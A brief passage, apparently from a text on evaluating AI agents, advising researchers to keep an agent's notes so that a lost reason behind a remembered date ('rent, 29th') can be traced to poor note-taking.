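Researchers should also save the agent's notes. If the agent wrote down only "rent, 29th" at the start, it may have lost the reason for that date before the reform was announced. The remedy would then be to improve its notes rather than its judgement.
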